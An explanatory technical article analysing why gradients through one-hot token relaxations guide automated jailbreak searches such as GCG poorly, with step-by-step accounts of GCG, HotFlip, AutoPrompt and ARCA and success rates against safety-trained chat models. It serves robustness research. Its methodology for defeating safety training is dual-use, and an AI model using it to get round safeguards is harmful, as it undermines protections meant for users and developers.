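# Why gradients through one-hot token relaxations poorly guide discrete prompt search

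## Tokens, embeddings and the search for a prompt

Automated prompt search uses a program to look for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Researchers use it largely to test safety training, by looking for inputs that produce answers the model was trained to refuse. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG and most related methods borrow an idea from attacks on image classifiers. They compute a gradient, which describes how the model's output would respond to a very small change in the input, and use it to guess which piece of text to replace. The guess is often wrong, partly because of how text enters a language model.

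### From text to vectors

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define tokens as words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can read. Many developers build it with byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the pair into a new symbol and repeats. For example, it might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, so the designer can choose it.

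Each token has a number. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model receives the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, together with a short standing instruction, as a list of 29 numbers. One of them is 104807, so this vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries. The numbers are only labels, so although "and" is 326 and "of" is 328, token 327 is not a blend of the two.

The model then replaces each number by an embedding, a vector of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that stands for the token at the model's input. The embeddings sit in a matrix $E$ with one row per vocabulary token, and token number 5 simply selects row 5. The chapter *Transformers*, from an earlier draft of the same textbook, describes this lookup in a second way. Write the token as a one-hot vector $x$, as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else, and multiply it by the matrix:

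$$xE = \sum_{v=1}^{|V|} x_v E_v$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $E_v$ is row $v$. Every term with $x_v = 0$ vanishes, and what remains is 1 times row 5. A prompt of $N$ tokens is a stack of $N$ one-hot vectors, and one multiplication yields all $N$ embeddings. (Models also encode where in the text each token stands, but replacing a token does not alter its position.)

The multiplication matters to prompt search because it also works for vectors that are not one-hot, though it is an inefficient way to fetch a row for someone who only wants to run the model. For example, a vector with 0.5 at "and" and 0.5 at "of" gives the midpoint between their embeddings. The network can process that midpoint like any other vector, although no text would produce it. Because the formula allows these in-between values, which a lookup by token number does not, we can use calculus to find how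 the output would change if a single entry of $x$ rose by a tiny amount.

### The target loss

A search needs a score to lower. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "So long and thanks for", and it assigns probability .44 to "all" as the next word, .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". Suppose someone wants the model to continue with "that", and may put extra tokens in front of the phrase. The target loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the chosen output:

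$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss for "that" starts at 2.53, compared with 0.82 for "all". It would reach zero only if the model gave the target a probability of 1. An addition to the prompt that raised the probability of "that" from .08 to .5 would lower the loss to 0.69, and the search is for such additions.

The loss for a target of several tokens is the sum of the losses for each token. In the same example, the model gives "the" a probability of .77 once "all" is in the text, so the loss for "all the" is 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compute the loss of longer targets this way in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They feed in the earlier target tokens as though the model had already produced them, so one pass through the network scores the whole target. They target only the opening of a reply,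 because they found that a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it. The target loss is therefore a proxy for the kind of reply the searcher wants, since it measures the probability of one particular beginning.

### Aligned models and access to them

After its first round of training, a language model does little reliably except predict text. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on preferences. Jurafsky and Martin describe the preference data as a prompt with two replies, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. In one of their examples, a user going out to the cinema asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone, and the chosen reply declines. In this literature, an aligned model is one that has gone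 through such training and is supposed to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. The network can still output the rejected reply, but with low probability, so a prompt search that targets that reply starts with a high loss.

An adversarial prompt is an input optimized to bring out discouraged behaviour in a model. Carlini and colleagues distinguish it from "social engineering", which people do by hand, for example by asking a chatbot to play a rude character. The text a program finds may be meaningless. In a chat system, the program can change only the user's message. The application then adds the markers that open the model's turn, so the program never controls the last tokens before the reply.

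The developer of an open-weight model publishes all the numbers in the network, so anyone who downloads them can calculate the exact target loss of any prompt and its gradient. This is called white-box access. The developer of a closed-weight model only lets outsiders send text and read replies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why robustness researchers have mostly preferred to test with white-box access. It permits the strongest attacks, and a defence that relies on secrecy is vulnerable once the secret gets out. People without access to gradients can still try out prompts and keep the better ones. So if the gradient is a poor guide for text, white-box access gives less of an advantage than supposed.

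### Counting successes

Papers on prompt search usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the search makes the model comply. This rate depends a good deal on who or what judges whether the model complied.

The crudest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check the reply against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 29 strings, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule misclassifies gibberish as a success and a fully compliant answer that mentions something is illegal as a failure. Carlini and colleagues instead checked whether the reply contained a chosen toxic word. They read a sample of the outputs and found this test mostly right, with fewer than ten doubtful cases.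 One of these contained swearing directed at the user, followed by a claim to be joking and an offer to help.

Later studies mostly use a second language model to judge success. In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues criticized this practice, citing work in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing and noting that a proprietary judge may change between studies. Success rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge. Schwinn and colleagues suggest scoring search algorithms on the objective they optimize, such as the probability of a given reply, which requires no judge. This is also a cleaner measure of how well gradients guide a search.

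### Gradient descent on images

The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each number being adjusted, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases and the others are held fixed. Gradient descent moves every number a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes at the new point, and repeats. Developers train networks by applying this procedure to the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and applies it to the input.

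The procedure works well on images because a pixel's brightness can be changed by a very small amount. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) limit the change in each pixel to a small amount $\epsilon$, then move every pixel by exactly that amount in a single step, in the direction indicated by its slope. To explain why this works, they consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. This total increases with $n$ even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed, so in a large image many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ at a quarter of the brightness range, the step produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier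 and 89.4% in a deeper network. For a photograph, a change equal to the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image can store was enough to alter the label.

Many smaller steps do better than one big one, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes. The usual version is projected gradient descent. To lower a target loss, it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t})\right)\right)$$

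where $x$ is now the image, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond its allowance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how dependable this is. Their attack raises the loss on the correct label, so their formula has a plus sign where this one has a minus. From random starting points around the same image, the loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. They then restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses bunched together with no outliers. They could not exclude some isolated, much worse input that gradients never reach. Still, they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do significantly better, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the method as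 the standard benchmark attack for judging defences.

Gradient-based optimization of an image relies on small steps. The gradient measured before a small step is still roughly right after it, and small changes to thousands of pixels at once can have a substantial combined effect. A search over text can only replace whole tokens. In the one-hot vector, one entry drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, and no smaller edit is possible at that position. The gradient describes how the loss changes at the very start of a move from "and" towards "of", but choosing a replacement requires knowing the loss after the full swap. The search cannot stop halfway to measure the gradient again, because no token corresponds to that point.

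### Two explanations of a failed search

Carlini and colleagues tried two search methods from before GCG, called ARCA and GBDA, on three models. GPT-2 has no chat or safety training, LLaMA in their set-up had no explicit alignment, and Vicuna is a version of LLaMA with further training to prevent toxic output. Each search could alter up to 30 tokens, placed either before or after the user's question, and had to make the model emit a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The success rates were:

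| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Something other than alignment can also defeat these searches. In the left-hand ARCA column, they succeeded even less often against LLaMA, which lacks the safety training, than against Vicuna. Only the right-hand column, with its fall from 61% to 8%, seems to show a large benefit from alignment.

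The same team then attacked models that accept images as well as text. These models turn the image into vectors and pass them to the language model alongside the word embeddings, so an attacker can run projected gradient descent on the pixels. With at most 500 steps per attempt, the attack succeeded every time on all four systems tested, including two versions of Mini GPT-4, which feeds its image vectors into Vicuna. Inputs that overcome the training therefore exist, and gradient descent finds them easily when the input can vary smoothly. But it may be that none of them can be written in tokens, since the rows of the embedding matrix are a tiny selection from all possible vectors.

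Schwinn and colleagues recall that an attacker who could change an image without limit could always fool a classifier, if only by substituting a different picture, so an unlimited attack that failed pointed to a faulty evaluation. Automated attacks on language models already have no limit on how far the text may change, and they still often fail. Carlini and colleagues see two possible explanations. The search may be too weak to find adversarial prompts that exist, or the aligned model may be truly robust, with no such prompts within reach. ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna could therefore reflect either a weak search or a robust model, and in the second case a better search would do little better. Carlini and colleagues went on to separate the two explanations by testing the searches on problems with a known solution.

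## How the one-hot gradient scores every swap

A prompt search can use the one-hot gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would change the target loss. It could find the true change by making each swap and running the model, but that would take a separate run for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The gradient estimate takes far less computation.

### From the gradient to the linear estimate

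Suppose one position in the prompt currently holds token $a$ and all other positions are fixed. The token's one-hot vector $x$ selects its embedding $v = xW$, where $W$ is the embedding matrix (the $E$ of the earlier formula). The gradient $g$ of the target loss with respect to $v$ has one slope for each number in the embedding.

Now raise entry $i$ of the one-hot vector by a tiny amount. This adds the same tiny fraction of token $i$'s embedding, $W[i]$, to $v$, and the loss changes at the rate

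$$s_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = g \cdot W[i]$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies each number in $g$ by the matching number in $W[i]$ and adds up the results. Repeating this for every token gives the one-hot gradient, with one score $s_i$ per vocabulary entry. The score is strongly negative if adding some of the token's embedding would quickly lower the loss.

This score doesn't yet describe a swap, because it measures the effect of adding some of token $i$ while all of token $a$ stays in place. A swap also takes $a$ out, which subtracts its score. If the slopes stayed the same all the way through the swap, the loss would change by

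$$\hat{\Delta}_{a \to i} = s_i - s_a = g \cdot (W[i] - W[a])$$

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the linear estimate of a swap's change in loss from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. The true change is this estimate plus a remainder, which the search ignores when it ranks swaps.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

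Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens. The prompt has two positions, both holding the token $a$. The gradient is $(1, -2)$ at the first position and $(-4, -1)$ at the second.

| Token | Embedding | Score, position 1 | Estimated change, position 1 | Score, position 2 | Estimated change, position 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ (current) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
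| $b$ | (0, 1) | −2 | −3 | −1 | +3 |
| $c$ | (1, 1) | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| $d$ | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | 4 | +8 |

At position 1, token $b$ scores $1 \times 0 + (-2) \times 1 = -2$. The current token, $a$, scores 1, so the estimated change from swapping $a$ for $b$ is $-2 - 1 = -3$. The estimates for $c$ and $d$ are both −2, although $d$ is twice as far from $a$ as $c$ is.

Subtracting the current token's score doesn't change the ranking of swaps within a position. Every estimate at position 1 is the score minus 1, so $b$ comes first either way. But the subtraction can change the ranking across positions. The lowest score in the table is −5, for $c$ at position 2, so a search using scores alone would make that swap. The token already there scores −4, so the swap should lower the loss by only 1, whereas putting $b$ at position 1 should lower it by 3. A search that compares swaps across the whole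 prompt therefore has to subtract the current token's score, while one that ranks swaps separately at each position does not.

### What one backward pass replaces

A forward pass runs the network once from input to output and computes the target loss of one prompt. A backward pass then goes from the loss back through the same layers to compute $g$ at every position. A single matrix multiplication turns these gradients into scores for the whole vocabulary.

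With 20 adjustable positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible swaps. Computing their exact losses would take one forward pass each, while the linear estimates for all of them take one forward pass, one backward pass and the multiplication. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found that scoring the vocabulary this way took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered.

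Timings from Li and colleagues give an idea of how much time the gradient saves. A GCG run that evaluated 256,000 prompts on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight chat model, took 49 minutes. At that rate, computing the exact loss of all 640,000 swaps would take about two hours per replacement, or about six weeks for 500 replacements.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The linear estimate predates chat models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to attack a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. The one-hot vectors stand for characters, and the search looks for the largest positive estimate because its goal is to raise the loss on the correct topic. It compares changes across the whole text and subtracts the current character's score. In one story, replacing the last letter of "mood" changed the classifier's answer from World to Sci/Tech,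 with 95% confidence.

To combine several changes, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions and extends each of them. After every change, it takes a new gradient at the altered text and adds the estimate to a running total. It ranks candidates by these totals alone, without computing the exact loss. Even so, when allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the search made the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of 0.9 on more than 90% of the stories it tried. This task was easier than steering a language model towards one particular sentence, because the classifier had only four possible answers and any wrong one would do.

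Wallace and colleagues looked for a short run of tokens that would change a model's answer on any input from a dataset, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs. They used the linear estimate to shortlist the best few tokens at each position, then ran a beam search over the positions from left to right, scoring each option by its actual loss on the batch. Placing three words found this way before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried projected gradient descent and found that the linear estimate converged faster.

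*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a harmless problem, finding out what a language model has learned. Shin and colleagues turned tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems and searched for extra tokens that made the right answer more probable. Each step scores the vocabulary at one position, without subtracting the current token's score, and takes the top $k$ tokens as the candidate set. It then runs the model on all $k$ altered prompts and keeps the best one. For judging film reviews, they tried candidate sets of 10 and 100. The prompts they found brought the model RoBERTa to 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

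ARCA, one of the two searches that Carlini and colleagues tried on Vicuna, can change the output as well as the prompt. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* to search for prompt-output pairs, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later tokens but not how probable the token itself is, so it is zero at the last output token. ARCA computes the token's own probability exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. It uses the linear estimate only for the effect on later tokens, averaging gradients taken at several random tokens, and then checks the top candidates exactly. Like AutoPrompt, it updates one position at a time.

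GCG dropped that restriction. It lists promising tokens for every position and tests a random selection from all the lists. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* compares GCG with AutoPrompt at 512 evaluations per step for 500 steps. GCG made Vicuna produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. Both methods use the same kind of gradient, so the gap must come from how they choose which swaps to evaluate. Some of it may come from repeats, because if AutoPrompt drew 512 times from one position's list of 256 tokens, at least half of its draws repeated earlier ones.

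The one-hot form also lets GCG combine scores from different models. Two models with the same vocabulary each produce one score per token, so the search can add the scores even if the models' embeddings differ in length.

### One iteration of GCG

In the original experiments, GCG adjusts 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, one iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt, and compute the 20 × 32,000 table of scores.
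2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative scores. This leaves 5,120 swaps, less than 1% of the table.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random as the candidate set, choosing a position first and then a token from its shortlist.
4. Make each swap in a separate copy of the prompt and compute its exact target loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

The scores matter only in the second step. Every shortlisted token is equally likely to enter the candidate set, whether it ranks first or 256th. In each iteration, the swap with the best linear estimate has only about a one in ten chance of being tested. The fifth step doesn't compare the best candidate with the current prompt, so if all 512 swaps increase the loss, GCG still adopts the one that increases it least.

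Over 500 iterations, this requires 512 × 500 = 256,000 exact evaluations but only 500 backward passes. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the evaluations went to prompts the search had already tested. They also ran GCG on Llama-2-7B with 64 candidates per step instead of 512, which took 7 minutes instead of 49 and gave an average final loss of 0.350 instead of 0.247. The eightfold increase in evaluations therefore lowered the loss, but not dramatically.

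The procedure works with any loss that has a gradient and can be computed quickly. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used GCG to look for the text behind a generated image. Generating an image for every candidate would have required at least 512 images per step, so they scored candidates with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

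### The gradient proposes and the loss decides

Since GCG makes its final choice by exact loss, it can tolerate a fairly inaccurate gradient. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this by removing the backward pass. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the numbers inside the network partway through a forward pass, and used the prediction to fill the shortlists. The rest of GCG stayed the same. On HarmBench, a standard set of test requests, the attack success rates over 25 steps were:

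| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The differences are well within the margin of error. Ciosek and colleagues explain that the predicted gradient only has to get enough useful swaps onto the shortlists. But we can't tell from this result how much the gradient contributes, since the prediction may preserve whatever is useful in the gradient. They also tried a random string of tokens on each request, which did worse wherever GCG had any success. That test involved no search, so we still don't know how GCG would do with random shortlists and the same exact evaluations.

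The exact evaluations protect GCG only from linear estimates that are too favourable. A bad swap may reach the candidate set, but the forward pass wasted on it reveals its true loss. If the estimate is too pessimistic, a swap that would have lowered the loss can rank outside the top 256 at its position, and GCG then never tests it in that iteration.

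## Why the linear estimate fails when a whole token changes

GCG fills its shortlists using the gradient at the current prompt, but swapping a token moves the prompt to another point, where the gradient may be quite different. The error in the linear estimate depends on how much the gradient changes along the path between the two points.

### The size of the remainder

Let $d = W[i] - W[a]$ be the difference between the new token's embedding and the old one's. If the loss is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the true change exactly:

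$$\Delta_{a \to i} = g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

The first term is the linear estimate and the second is the remainder. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at some point on the straight line between the two embeddings. Each entry is how fast one slope changes as one number in the embedding rises. If the loss were linear, $H$ would be zero and the estimate would be exact.

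Dividing $d^\top H d$ by the squared length of $d$ gives the curvature of the loss in the direction of the swap. The remainder is therefore half the curvature times the squared length. If $M$ is the largest curvature, of either sign, in any direction along the line, then

$$|\text{remainder}| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert d \rVert^2$$

Li and colleagues describe the remainder as shrinking faster than the distance between the embeddings. This is true as the distance approaches zero, but the distance between any two given tokens is fixed. The bound is more useful here because it applies at any distance. It grows with the square of the distance, so a swap between embeddings three times as far apart can have a remainder nine times as large.

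$M$ is a worst case, and the curvature in most directions may be much lower. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that moving models' weights a moderate distance in a random direction left benchmark scores unchanged, while even a short move in the worst direction ruined them. They argue that the same weakness extends to inputs, because a change to the embedding weights can have the same effect as a change to the input vector. But the swaps that GCG shortlists don't point in random directions, so we can't assume that the curvature along them is low.

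### Two swaps compared

Suppose the curvature is 1 along each of two possible swaps. Swap A has length 1 and a linear estimate of −0.3. Swap B has length 0.3 and a linear estimate of −0.1. The last row of the table shows a move only a tenth of the way to A.

| Change | Length | Linear estimate | Remainder | True change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap A | 1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Swap B | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.045 | −0.055 |
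| A tenth of the way to A | 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.005 | −0.025 |

The gradient ranks A first, although A raises the loss and B lowers it. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way to A changes the loss by $-0.3t + 0.5t^2$. The loss falls until $t = 0.3$, returns to its starting value at $t = 0.6$ and is 0.2 higher at A. Gradient descent on a continuous input could stop at $t = 0.3$, where the loss is 0.045 lower, but no token exists at that point.

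GCG's exact evaluations would catch the error in A's estimate, but not an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a third swap, C, also has length 1, but an estimate of +0.1 and a curvature of −1. Its remainder is −0.5, so it would lower the loss by 0.4, far more than B. But its positive estimate would probably keep it off the shortlist.

High curvature doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong. If every swap had a remainder of +0.5, all the estimates would be wrong by the same amount and their order would still be right. The ranking fails when the remainders differ from swap to swap by more than the estimates do.

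### Why the estimate works for small changes to images

Cutting the move towards A to a tenth of its length cuts the linear estimate to a tenth and the remainder to a hundredth. The estimate of −0.03 is then close to the true change of −0.025. Image attacks also take steps small enough for the linear estimate to be close.

This still holds when an attack changes every pixel at once. Suppose the attack moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ against its slope, and the slopes have an average size of $m$. The linear estimate is a fall of $\epsilon m n$. The squared length of the change is $\epsilon^2 n$, so the remainder is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} M \epsilon^2 n$, where $M$ is the maximum curvature. The remainder is therefore at most $M\epsilon/(2m)$ times as large as the estimate. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so for a given $M$ the attacker can make the relative error as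 small as desired by reducing $\epsilon$.

A token swap has no $\epsilon$ that can be reduced to make the linear estimate more accurate. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan et al., 2025) draws the same contrast between images and text, and reports that the gradient's ranking typically agrees closely with the true ranking for images but hardly at all for tokens.

### How far apart the embeddings are

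If most tokens had close neighbours, a search could restrict itself to short swaps like B. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, measured how the embeddings of eight models are arranged, as groundwork for a text generator that operates on embeddings. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and compared 4,096 randomly chosen tokens from each model with the rest of its vocabulary. Their measure was the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. At length 1, a cosine of $c$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, which gives these distances for four of the models:

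| Model | Average cosine, any other token | Average cosine, nearest token | Distance, any other token | Distance, nearest token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.232 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.016 | 0.336 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.030 | 0.431 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Moonlight-16B | 0.023 | 0.494 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

A typical swap therefore moves the input vector by about 1.4 times its own length, and even the nearest token is usually more than one length away. Because the bound on the remainder depends on the squared distance, choosing the nearest token instead of a random one lowers the bound by about a fifth in Qwen3-8B and a third in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, only about one token in a hundred has a neighbour closer than 0.8, so swaps as short as B, at 0.3, must be very rare.

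Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, also attribute the errors of AutoPrompt and GCG to distance. They search for glitch tokens, which make a model malfunction. For example, the model may fail to repeat the token when asked. Their search considers only the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, but most of these are not very close. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, a token has on average fewer than two neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.3. If the embeddings are of similar length, about 30 of the 32 neighbours are therefore more than 1.18 times that length away from the current token.

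Studies of continuous changes to embeddings allow much smaller moves than a token swap. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2 against an attack that may move each embedding by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers changes of about 0.001 in each number of an embedding in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Even the closest pair among its 30,522 tokens differs by 0.030 in at least one number, and a typical token differs from its nearest neighbour by 0.106. A model that withstands these changes could still respond very differently to a swap, and a gradient that predicts their effects well could still be useless for choosing a token.

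### One gradient for the whole vocabulary

At each position, the scores of all 32,000 tokens come from a single vector $g$, which has only a few thousand numbers. This forces the scores into patterns that the true losses don't have to follow. In the earlier four-token vocabulary, the embedding of $c$ is the sum of the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, so its score must be the sum of their scores, whatever the rest of the prompt is. This sum is 1 − 2 = −1 at the first position and −4 − 1 = −5 at the second. The true loss could still be very low for $c$ and high for $a$ and $b$ if $c$ were the one word that completed a familiar phrase.

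The same thing happens in a real model. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a common length, then the scores of 4,096 tokens with linearly independent embeddings determine the scores of the other 27,904. The gradient therefore contains no information specific to any one of those other tokens.

The inner product also favours tokens with long embeddings. We can write the score as

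$$s_i = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert W[i] \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the token's embedding. If two embeddings point in the same direction and one is twice as long, its score is twice as large. A long embedding that points roughly the right way can outrank a short one that points exactly the right way. Long embeddings also tend to make for long swaps. Since most pairs of embeddings are nearly at right angles, the squared distance between two tokens is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The top of the shortlist may therefore contain a disproportionate number of tokens with large remainders.

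Short embeddings cause the reverse problem. Wu and colleagues note that glitch tokens often have unusually short embeddings, probably because the model rarely saw them in training. Such a token's score is close to zero at every position, even if the token would change the output drastically, so its score will seldom be among the 256 most negative.

### An optimal choice for the linearized loss

Wang and colleagues prove that the token GCG ranks first at a position is the best possible replacement there, but only for the linearized loss, which is the loss without its remainder. Replacing token $a$ with token $i$ changes the linearized loss by $s_i - s_a$. Since $s_a$ is the same for every candidate at that position, the token with the lowest score gives the largest fall.

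This does not guarantee progress on the actual loss. The proof works for any loss with a gradient, even one whose linear estimate is unrelated to the true change. In the example above, A is the optimal choice for the linearized loss, but it makes the actual loss worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard gradient attacks on images are optimal in a similar sense. For a small change to an image, however, the linearized loss is close to the actual one.

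Optimizing the linear estimate more thoroughly can even make the search worse. When a search picks the lowest of 32,000 inaccurate estimates, it tends to pick one that is too low, because underestimating a token's loss improves its rank. GCG's random draws and exact evaluations partly prevent this. By the proposition, GCG's ranking already minimizes the linearized loss exactly at a single position, so a better shortlist has to use other information, such as the distance to each token or the exact losses of earlier candidates.

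### When gradient-informed proposals work

Statisticians use the same linear estimate to draw random samples from distributions over discrete objects, such as sentences or grids of on/off switches. A function $f(x)$ gives the log-probability of each object up to an unknown constant. The sampler starts with any object and repeatedly proposes a change, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes each object's long-run frequency match its probability. It works faster when the changes it proposes are likely to be accepted.

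A very good way to propose a change is to favour those that raise $f$, with weights proportional to $\exp(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta f)$, but this requires the exact value of $f$ for every possible change. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, replaced $\Delta f$ with the linear estimate. They proved that, per step, their sampler is at least $c$ times as efficient as the exact version, where

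$$c = e^{-\frac{1}{2} M D^2}$$

Here $M$ is the maximum curvature of $f$, and $D$ is the length of the longest move the sampler may propose. The proof uses the same bound on the remainder as above. The guarantee is good if the curvature is low and the moves are short.

Their example is the Ising model, a grid of switches in which neighbouring switches tend to agree. For a weak tendency, $M$ is at most 0.8, and flipping one switch is a move of length 1, which gives $c = 0.67$ for a grid of any size. This guarantee is too modest, because the formula for an Ising model adds up products of neighbouring switches. It is therefore linear in each switch if the others stay fixed, and the linear estimate for a single flip is exact. Errors appear only if several switches flip together. A language model's loss has no such structure. Any two one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so for token swaps $c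 = e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the curvature with respect to the one-hot entries. A curvature of 5 would reduce the guaranteed efficiency to less than 1%. The real efficiency could be much higher, as it is for the Ising model, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The evidence from text is mixed. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a small neural network to score sentences of up to 20 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The sampler could choose among 200,000 changes at each step, and just over 70% of its proposals were accepted. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, tested samplers for language models such as GPT-2. When they used the plain linear estimate over the whole vocabulary, the acceptance rate was close to zero, which they attribute to extremely large errors at distant embeddings. Their samplers worked well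 with a penalty on distance.

So the discreteness of text doesn't by itself make the gradient useless. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their network on samples from the same sampler, which may have pushed it towards a function the sampler could handle. GPT-2 wasn't trained this way, which possibly explains the difference. GCG also needs less accuracy than these samplers, because it needs only one good swap among 512, while a sampler makes one proposal per step and stalls if the acceptance rule keeps rejecting its proposals.

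Besides low curvature and short moves, the linear estimate needs the function's values between the discrete points to be informative about its values at those points. Suppose the loss is 0 at "and" and −1 at "of", and let $t$ run from 0 to 1 between their embeddings. Both $-t$ and $-t + 3t(1-t)$ fit these values. At "and", the first function has a slope of −1, so the linear estimate for the swap is exactly right. The second has a slope of +2, so the estimate has the wrong sign. Ordinary language-model training involves only real tokens, so it does little to favour the first function over the second. Du and colleagues make the general point that gradients at the discrete points do not determine the function's values there.

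Later work on discrete sampling treats this as a serious restriction. *Reheated Gradient-based Discrete Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) explicitly assumes that the function has a natural continuous version. In *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (2023), Xiang, Zhu and colleagues observe that such a version often does not exist or gives poor guidance, and they build their proposals without it. If there are several continuous versions, Grathwohl and colleagues advise choosing the one whose gradient changes most slowly. Prompt search does not allow this choice, because the model's developer has already fixed the network. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) adds that a linear estimate cannot capture interactions between positions, which matters when a sampler changes several positions at once.

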